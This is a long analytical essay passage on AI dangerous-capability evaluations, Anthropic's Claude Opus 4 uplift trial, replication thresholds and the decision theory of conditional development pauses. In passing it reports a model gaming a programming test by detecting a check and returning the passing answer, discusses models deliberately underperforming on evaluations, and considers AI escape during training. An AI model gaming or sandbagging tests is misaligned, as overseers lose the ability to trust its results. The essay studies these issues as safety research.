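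Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts its tests by the conclusion they can support. A rule-out test is easier than the real task and is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. A rule-in test, which is meant to show that a model is above the threshold, has to be much more demanding and usually involves an experiment with human volunteers. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

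Some tests have both a lower and an upper limit. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Their system card, a document describing the models and their test results, reports two long virology exercises. A score below 50% counted as evidence that a model was under Anthropic's threshold for help with biological weapons, a score above 80% counted as evidence that it was over, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one exercise and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither result ruled the capability out. The verdict on each model still depended on judgment, and Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

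### Where a score can mislead

Testers see only what a model does with the prompts, tools and time they give it. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is never finished. OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

The way testers count attempts can affect a score as much as the choice of model. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but its score rose to 81% when Anthropic gave it 30 attempts at each question and kept the best one. Anthropic preferred the average, arguing that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is reasonable when answers are hard to check, but it would be a poor one for a cyberattack, where the attacker can run each attempt and see whether it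 works.

Tests with human volunteers can also underestimate a model, because the volunteers may not know how to use it well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. The people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the people using them, so more skilful users might have gained more than the trial measured.

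Making a weapon also requires hands-on work, which those on-screen problems didn't test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the advantage remains in a laboratory. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

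Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with individual steps. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models completed the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So models of roughly the same generation multiplied accuracy on a computer by about four, but success in the lab by perhaps 1.4.

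This may be partly because novices cannot tell when a model is wrong. The models often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and volunteers with access to models requested the right materials no more often than those without. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The volunteers may also have failed to get the most out of the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task common enough to analyse this way.

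The trial was also too small to show much about the whole process. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate pieces. They were harder in others, because a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or a partner.

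Errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the answers to a test are in a model's training data, a high score may measure memory. Anthropic used six computational biology tests meant to require original analysis, but found that models could do very well on some of them by searching the literature or recalling what they had learned in training. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one public benchmark because a few participants had found its questions online. Neither group reported an estimate of how much leakage had raised the scores.

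A test is saturated when every new model passes it, and it can then no longer be used to rule out a dangerous capability. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists average 22.1% on its hardest format, and Anthropic's models had passed that mark before Opus 4. Another test asked a model to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had planned to treat success in fewer than 20% of trials as evidence that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so the company stopped using the test for that purpose.

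The hardest error to measure arises when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. A model that deliberately did badly would undermine rule-out tests in particular, because they work only if failure shows a lack of ability. OpenAI says testers can respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The second option is hard to carry out because the testers do not know the true score. OpenAI includes this behaviour among its Research Categories, so the behaviour has no threshold of its own.

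Models can also game a test to raise their score. The system card for Opus 4 describes a programming exercise in which the model concluded that one of the checks was mistaken. The model then wrote code that detected when that check was running and returned the answer needed to pass it, so anyone who looked only at the score would have counted this as a success.

### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

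Anthropic's policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). All its models before Opus 4 had the ordinary protections of ASL-2. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The most direct test of this ability was an uplift trial.

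Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The others could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
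| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

In Anthropic's analysis of the threat, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the first limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule the capability out.

The small size of the groups is a reason for that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the ratio is 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If the ± figures are margins of error on the averages, the range is wider.

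The trial could not have reached the upper limit. Because the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of only four. Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the difference could not exceed 0.75. On that reading, the trial could have shown that Opus 4 was under the threshold or left the question open, but it could not have shown that the model was over the threshold.

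The ratio of two scores also doesn't measure how much more likely an attack is to succeed. Every plan in the trial contained at least one critical failure, so a plan that scored 63% might have had no better chance of working than one that scored 25%. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for the real world, which also involves hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, but it used similar limits anyway to be conservative.

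Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and reported substantially higher risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far short of Anthropic's limit of 27. But Anthropic considered this test unreliable because the results depended heavily on the human graders.

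### Protections without a finding

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic explained that its policy applied the stricter standard both to models that had reached a threshold and to models that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". If further testing showed that the model was below the threshold, the company might remove or adjust the protections.

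The new measures included classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related help. They also included more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Some of these limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, since a thief would have to copy a very large file. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided to prepare these measures while its best model did not yet require them. By the time the tests became inconclusive, it could apply the protections without delaying the release.

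Anthropic expected laboratory evidence to help settle the question. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols. The pilot showed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without a model. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed, and helped fund the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues.

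That trial could not keep up with new model releases. METR (2026), formerly ARC Evals, reported that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Volunteers received two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Preparing and running the study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, when the tested models were no longer the best available.

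### The zone of ambiguity

In the same month, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and wrote that it had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected.

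Anthropic could handle the ambiguity internally by adding protections whenever it was unsure. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that its own uncertainty made the case weak. It gave this as one of several reasons for rewriting its policy that month. An industry-wide conditional pause would face the same difficulty, because competitors would have to stop based on a finding that the first company could not make confidently.

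METR explains how the zone arose. Until about 2025, a company could clear a model by showing that it did worse than experts on biology questions. Then OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and companies could no longer clear models this way. METR proposed running large trials about every six months to check whether people are still correctly interpreting the quick tests that companies use in between. It limited the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back if a trial six months later gives a worrying result.

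Better trials would still not show how much harm a given uplift would lead to. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a threshold stated as a ratio of laboratory success rates is not directly a threshold on risk. The forecasters' estimates of the risk moved much closer together after they saw the results of the 2025 trial and one another's predictions. The trial could therefore narrow a disagreement about risk, even though it could not settle which side of the line a current model was on.

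By July 2026, Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 5 and renamed its thresholds, but it was still describing how it would "treat" a model, as it had with Opus 4 more than a year earlier. It wrote that it would treat Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new ones, and it kept the ASL-3 protections.

### The replication lines of 2023, applied to later models

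The 2023 post described autonomous replication as easier to judge, and proposed drawing the line at either 80% of the subtasks at 80% reliability or ten of the twelve ARC Evals tasks. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) had tested four agents on the twelve tasks. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude, each connected to software that let it run commands on a computer and, in most cases, browse the web. When an agent refused a task, a human overseer edited the refusal so that the agent would continue.

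The best agent completed four tasks. It found a password in a set of files, made a phone call through an online service, listed the most-read BBC articles and looked up an election result on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight. The agents got stuck in loops, invented results or lost track of their passwords. One agent, asked to steal a consenting student's login details, researched a different person with the same name. GPT-4 was therefore six tasks short of the line, and Kinniment and colleagues judged all four agents to be far from replicating on their own.

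The people who built the tests did not extend that confidence to later models, though the post's author had seen no reason for a hypothetical GPT-4.5 to be different. They had not fine-tuned the agents for the tasks, and they noted that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, apparently because OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful. They also wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about a next-generation model, for example one made with 100 times as much effective compute, unless developers also tested that model during training.

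How early the ten-task line would trigger a pause depends on which ten tasks a model passes. Kinniment and colleagues considered only some of the tasks, such as the phishing attack and modifying another language model, nearly as difficult as real replication. A model could fail both of these and still reach the line by passing the other ten, which include counting the dogs in a picture, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, writing a script that restarts a program, and installing a small language model on a rented server. Counting the dogs was hard in 2023 because the agents had to find separate software to interpret the picture, but later models can process it directly. Leading models of 2026 would very probably pass all ten, though this is inferred from the tasks and not from a rerun. If so, a government that had adopted this line in 2023 would have had to call a pause by now.

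Evidence on the other line comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its benchmark RepliBench measures separate skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers results up to the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* cites AISI figures showing that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

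A model that does exactly 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability, and fails all the rest, reaches the line with an average score of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A model with a lower average cannot have reached the line, and one with an average above about 96% must have. An average in between does not show which side of the line a model is on, because it could come from a model that is fairly good at everything or from one that is perfect at some subtasks and very poor at others. If AISI's tests count as the relevant subtasks, the best models' average of 60% by 2025 was close to the lowest score at which this line could trigger a pause.

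AISI considered those models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It also reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both findings describe the models of 2025, and leading models have become much more capable since. Still, the findings suggest that the lines from 2023 would have stopped development before the feared ability arrived, as the author intended. A developer could then have offered the same findings as a reason to resume, and regulators would have had to decide how long the findings remained valid.

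A model's results on the twelve tasks do not show whether it could get out of the laboratory during training, which was one of the 2023 worries. Kinniment and colleagues did not require a model to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control, because they wanted the threshold to be useful even if someone else had already leaked the weights.

### The rule-out standard

A rule-out standard allows development to continue only if there is evidence that the model is under the line, while the opposite standard stops development only if there is evidence that the model is over it. The two standards lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear.

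When a trial produces a range of plausible values for uplift, the rule-out standard compares the top of the range with the limit, while a standard that requires proof of danger compares the bottom. With a limit of 2.8 and a rough range of 1.8 to 3.6, Opus 4 is over the line by the rule-out standard but under it by the other. It is also under the line if the central estimate of 2.53 is used. Anthropic followed the rule-out standard when it decided to apply ASL-3, and it added a margin by requiring that a model be "sufficiently far" below the threshold.

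| Evidence | If development stops only on proof of danger | Under a rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 completes 4 of 12 replication tasks, with a line at 10 | Under the line | GPT-4 is under, but its successor needs its own test |
| Opus 4 uplift of 2.53, with a limit of 2.8 | Under | Over, because the result is too close |
| Laboratory uplift of about 1.4, with a range up to 2.62 | Under | Models of mid-2025 are barely under a limit of 2.8, and newer ones are over until tested |
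| Expert-level scores on quick biology tests | Under, because the scores do not prove danger | Over, because the tests no longer rule danger out |

The third row applies Anthropic's limit to a trial that had none of its own. It shows that a rule-out standard can clear a model when the evidence is good enough. Getting such evidence can require a much larger trial, however. On the same rough assumptions as before, if Opus 4's true uplift was 2.53, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group, instead of eight to ten, to bring the top of the range below 2.8.

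The best argument for a rule-out standard is that a developer cannot clear its model with weak tests. If regulators had to prove danger instead, a developer that ran small trials or made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities could carry on, because such tests would rarely produce the proof. A developer that chooses its own limit can still influence the result by choosing a generous one. Anthropic published its limit of 2.8 but not the calculation behind it.

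The main drawback of a rule-out standard is that once every new model passes the quick tests, it puts every new model over the line, whether or not any of them is dangerous. A conditional pause would then work much like an unconditional one that starts at the level of ability where the tests stopped being informative. The reader who in 2023 wanted to stop at GPT-4 would probably accept that outcome, but most supporters of a conditional pause would not, because they want development to pause only when there is a sign of danger.

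Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 is only a partial test of how such a standard would work in a pause. The company read an ambiguous result cautiously when that meant switching on protections it had already built, at what it later called a reasonable cost. If the same reading had required it to stop developing new models, it would have had a much stronger reason to emphasize that the result, 2.53, was below 2.8.

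## What a small classification error costs

Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 on a trial with a limit of 2.8. How much a developer should worry about a result that close depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A miss lets a company build a very dangerous system, and a false alarm stops work on a safe one. Lowering the danger threshold makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, so anyone who sets a threshold is choosing how many false alarms to accept for each miss prevented, whether or not they state that number.

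### The cut-off

Let *p* be the chance that a particular system is very dangerous, *L* the loss from building it if it is, and *C* the cost of pausing it if it is not. Building the system has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and pausing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Pausing is the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times *C*, the cut-off is 1%, and if *L* is 999 times *C*, it is 0.1%. A regulator can therefore have good reason to stop a system that is almost certainly safe.

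Whether to pause depends as much on how far a pause would reduce the risk as on how large the risk is. The formula assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that another company would build an equally dangerous system anyway. The pause would then prevent only a tenth of *L* on average, and with *L* at 99 times *C*, the cut-off would rise from 1% to about 9%.

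### What a test adds

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of the systems companies want to build are very dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 95% of the safe ones. For 1,000 systems, the results are:

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that such a system is dangerous | Pause it if *L* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 931 | 0.21% | about 466 × *C* |
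| Fails | 18 | 49 | 27% | about 2.7 × *C* |
| No test | 20 | 980 | 2% | 49 × *C* |

Most of the systems that fail the test are safe, because safe systems are much more common than dangerous ones. It is still right to pause every system that fails if a miss is at least about three times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is more than 466 times as bad should also pause the systems that pass, so the test is of no use to them. Between those two ratios, the best policy is to pause only the systems that fail.

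| Policy for 1,000 systems | Expected cost if *L* = 99 × *C* | Expected cost if *L* = 999 × *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything | 1,980 × *C* | 19,980 × *C* |
| Pause only what fails | 247 × *C* | 2,047 × *C* |
| Pause everything | 980 × *C* | 980 × *C* |

The commenter who attacked the conditional pause in 2023 wrote that it would take only a small error for a very dangerous system to get through. In this example, the acceptable error rate depends on the ratio of *L* to *C*. At 99 to 1, the test could miss 47% of dangerous systems and a pass would still justify building. At 999 to 1, it could miss no more than about 4.7%.

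If 10% of systems were dangerous instead of 2%, a system that passed the same test would have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which is over the 1% cut-off. The share of dangerous systems presumably grows as systems become more capable, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety each year even if the test stays equally accurate.

### Repeated risks

If a miss means extinction, the chance of at least one miss matters more than the average harm across 1,000 systems. The invented test would have an 88% chance of missing at least one of the 20 dangerous systems. Even a test with a 5% miss rate, applied to ten dangerous systems, has about a 40% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.5%.

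These calculations assume that misses are independent. In practice, a blind spot that hides one dangerous system would probably hide the next. In the extreme case, where the test either catches all ten systems or misses all ten, the chance of any miss is only 5%. That lower chance would be a real improvement if the harm is extinction, because only the first miss matters. It wouldn't help with harms that society can recover from, because all ten systems would get through together.

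Risks also add up over time, so a 1% limit is unclear unless it specifies whether it covers a month, a system or the whole of AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast an AI company should advance, gives the example of a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe, which comes to about 11% over a year. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests as an example that regulators might cap existential risk at 1% per company per month. With three leading companies, this corresponds to a total of around 40%. The cap is about 14,000 times the hourly rate of catastrophic failure that American regulators allow for an aircraft. The group calls it "enormously high" but proposed it because it estimated the risk at 75% if development continued at full speed.

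Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the example of a gambler who can lose everything. A gambler who keeps taking the same small chance of ruin, even one in 10,000 each time, and never stops will eventually be ruined. But if the first AI system carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never reach 2%. A conditional pause could account for this by capping the total risk from all the systems it allows.

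### Whether a 1% risk is enough to stop

The same commenter held that a 1% chance of a leak was reason enough not to build the next generation of models, because extinction was at stake. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has similarly said that even a 1% chance of such catastrophes is "not acceptable" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he goes further and wants the probability of extinction to be "infinitesimal".

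By the formula, stopping at 1% makes sense if extinction is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and in monetary terms it easily is. At about $8 million per life, the value used in Righetti's bioterrorism estimates, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of about $66 quadrillion. One ninety-ninth of that is more than $660 trillion, or over five years of world output. A pause of a year or two seems unlikely to cost that much.

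In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the loss in lives. He compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live 1,400 more years on average, instead of 40. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, people alive today would live longer on average with a launch as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

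Bostrom's 97% comes from the same formula as the 1%. Each person loses 1,360 years if a safe system is never launched (*C*) and 40 years if a dangerous one is launched (*L*). *C* is then 34 times *L*, so *C* / (*C* + *L*) is 97%.

The same way of counting gives a far lower cut-off for a pause than for a decision never to build. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. A one-year pause that would make the system safe therefore saves lives on balance if it removes a risk greater than 0.75%. A 1% risk would justify a pause of one year but not of two, and a ten-year pause would have to remove a risk of about 7%. These figures apply only to a system that would end most deaths, and delaying a model that just writes better software would do much less harm.

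Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will think a few years' delay matters little compared with the loss of everyone who would have lived later, so the cut-off falls towards zero. The life-expectancy calculation would also justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% each lived for 1,400 years, and few would accept that. Between these positions, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. So the 1% claim is correct under many ways of weighing the losses, but it depends on choosing one of them.

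The 2023 post dismissed the demand for reliability as Pascal's mugging. In the original puzzle, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed. That objection doesn't apply to a 1% chance, since people routinely insure their houses against fires that are less likely. It is a fair objection to a demand for certainty, because if only zero risk is acceptable, no test could ever clear a system, and the size of the imagined loss decides the question before anyone looks at the evidence.

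### Putting a number on *p*

Nobody knows *p*, and the published guesses are far apart. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes one expert who puts the existential threat above 50%, and it gives Bengio's 2023 estimate as about 20%. A participant in an EA Forum discussion put the yearly risk of extinction below one in a million. These are all guesses about AI in general, but the formula needs the chance that one particular system, with its particular protections, is very dangerous.

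A regulator often needs to know only whether *p* is above or below the cut-off. If serious estimates of *p* run from 0.5% to 20%, and *L* is 999 times *C*, everyone who made one should favour a pause. If *L* is 99 times *C*, they will disagree about whether to pause.

Disagreement among assessors can also push the working estimate up. Suppose that nine assessors say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%. The average is about 2.1%, so a regulator who trusts all ten equally and has a 1% cut-off should order a pause, even though nine of the ten estimates are below that. The choice of assessors therefore largely determines whether an average exceeds the cut-off. The AI Futures Project proposes combining outside assessors' estimates in a weighted average, but warns that companies would press the assessors for low numbers and that a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

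In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems. This is a reason to estimate *p* again whenever a developer adds or drops a protection. It doesn't make the estimate easier, and a developer who expects to make good choices may also expect a low *p*.

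People who can't assign probabilities to outcomes sometimes use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But pausing, like continuing, could end in extinction if somebody else carries on developing AI. Unless a pause can rule that out, maximin favours neither pausing nor continuing.

### Precaution and irreversible loss

The precautionary principle is an older attempt to deal with grave dangers that nobody can prove. Under its best-known statement, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the alarm among AI experts already meets this condition. It compares the situation to that of the small island states that pressed for action on climate change in the 1990s,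 when the science was less settled, and quotes the line "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

The Rio wording removes an excuse for doing nothing, but it keeps *C* in the comparison because it asks for cost-effective measures. It is compatible with a conditional pause, especially with a rule-out standard, which also doesn't wait for proof of danger.

Taleb and colleagues defend a stricter principle for cases of possible ruin, such as human extinction. Anyone who proposes a risky action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They argue that cost-benefit analysis is useless in such cases because a permanent loss is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs any finite gain. Under this argument, *L* is infinite and the cut-off is zero.

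The argument from infinity can be made against stopping as well as for it. If a harm is infinite because it never ends, then so is a benefit that never ends, such as the permanent cure of a disease. Stopping also carries some chance of ruin, for instance from an engineered pandemic that better AI would have prevented. If both courses risk infinite losses, they can be compared only by how likely each is to lead to ruin, which requires the same uncertain probabilities as before. Bostrom similarly describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", neither of them free of existential risk.

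The other argument holds even if the harm from ruin is finite. Conclusive evidence of ruin arrives too late to act on, so a record without disasters proves little, and it is reasonable to ask the developer to make the case for safety.

The strict principle also needs a threshold, because someone has to decide which activities could end in ruin. Taleb and colleagues reserve it for harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, and leave everything else to ordinary risk management. They place genetically modified crops above that threshold and nuclear energy mostly below it, which many scientists would dispute. An incident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but plainly not ruin, so even on their view a regulator could weigh it against the cost of preventing it. An AI system that escaped human control might well cause ruin, and so might a pandemic.

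### What a false alarm costs

Much of the case against early pauses is that *C* is larger than it looks, though it can seem negligible when the possible loss is extinction.

If a classification error causes a needless pause, part of the harm is lost benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if so, a needless delay would harm people who could have been cured sooner. Gan's model roughly estimates what customers would lose. In its main scenario, a company spends some months putting all its computing power into safety research and then goes back to developing stronger models. If that research is as productive as the best guess, the version with the smallest loss to customers takes 7.5 months and loses them 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. A more cautious version works even if the research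 is much less productive. Customers lose 13%, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the figures illustrate a possible trade-off and are not measurements.

A pause can also delay safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study, with weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown. On this view, the best time to pause is after the system exists but before anyone releases it widely. A pause years earlier uses up patience for pausing when the research is least productive. The 2023 post gave the same reason for preferring a later pause. That reasoning holds only if the developer can contain a very dangerous system while studying it, which the objector doubted.

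Overhang, the sudden leap when training resumes, grows with the length of the pause. At the rate of improvement assumed in the 2023 post, a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper over two years. The AI Futures Project compares computing power that an agreement holds back from development to "dry tinder", which could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. But Gan shows that the extra computing power can also be an advantage. If a company's computing power quadruples every year and it starts a year late, it can follow its original schedule, step for step, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety. Overhang is therefore mainly a danger of pauses that end all at once, and a limit on speed after the pause would reduce it.

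Less careful rivals are a harder problem. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a slowdown without global coordination could let the "least cautious" developers catch up (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Karnofsky had worried in *We're not ready* that calls for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one, in some countries and not others. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. By that estimate, the United States would keep its lead after one false alarm of a few months, but would lose it after a series of them.

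This harm differs in kind from the others because it is the same loss that the pause is meant to prevent. If pausing a safe system lets a careless rival take the lead, and this raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, then *C* is at least 1% of *L*. The cut-off can't be lower than about 1%, however terrible the catastrophe would be, because *C* grows in proportion to *L*.

False alarms also reduce trust. The first item on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire is that the pause comes too early, and people decide it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help.

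The objector answered the points about overhang and rivals by arguing that the only sensible pause is global and indefinite. It would last until there was a worldwide consensus on safety or a democratic mandate to proceed, and governments would lift it gradually to avoid sudden jumps. If everyone stops, no rival can catch up, and if the restrictions come off slowly, overhang does less harm. But the world would still lose the benefits of AI progress and the chance to do research on stronger models, and these losses would grow with every year of the pause. Bostrom also points out that parties to an agreement might cheat in secret, and that enforcement might require a powerful apparatus of control.

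### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection from 2023 runs roughly as follows:

1. Under a conditional pause, companies may build any system that the rule does not class as very dangerous.
2. Nobody can make that classification without error, so the rule will sometimes allow a very dangerous system.
3. Building even one such system could be a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
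4. Therefore the world should not rely on a conditional pause.

The statement about what companies may build is true by definition. Some error is also certain, for the same reasons that test scores are misleading. The objector's claim that a *small* error is enough to let through a dangerous system is true only of systems close to the line. The argument for a safety margin is that if the line is well below the point of real danger, a system let through by a small error is still safe.

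Whether anyone could undo the damage depends on the threat. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that has escaped. Escape during training is the objector's best example, because it can happen before the company has a test result to act on. Suppose that one in ten of the dangerous systems in the invented example would escape before anyone tested them. Then 0.2% of all the systems companies trained would escape, which is about the same as the risk that remains after a system passes the test. Improving the final test would not prevent these escapes. Only better containment, tests during training or a decision not to start training would help.

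Even if all of this is true, the conclusion does not follow. The first three steps show that a conditional pause has an expected loss greater than zero. The same is true of a ban on systems above a fixed size, which allows systems just below the limit and fails if somebody defies it. To reject conditional rules altogether, the objector must also show that some other rule governments could put in place would do better. In the invented example, pausing everything does better only if a miss is more than 466 times as bad as a false alarm. People who care greatly about future generations may well accept that ratio, but they would also have to show that the ban would hold nearly everywhere. Otherwise *C* must again include the careless rival, and the ratio may never get that high.

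A rule that responds to tests may do better than a fixed delay. Bostrom modelled a developer who doesn't know whether a finished system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and who tests it again each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under the best policy, the developer still launches sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing, which works better than any launch date fixed in advance. The gain is small, partly because the tests are weak and infrequent. The model assumes that the system can do no harm before launch.

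The objection is much stronger as an argument about where to set the threshold. For harms on the scale of extinction, most of the methods described above for weighing a limited pause set it at a few percent probability of danger or less. A regulator should then stop a system long before concluding that it is probably dangerous, and should treat a pass on a mediocre test as weak evidence of safety.

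A global conditional pause would deal with rivals just as well as a global ban, and would need much the same treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland in effect argues that the danger is already great enough to stop. A supporter of conditional pauses could agree with that, since it doesn't depend on tests being unreliable.

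## How far below the danger point to set the line

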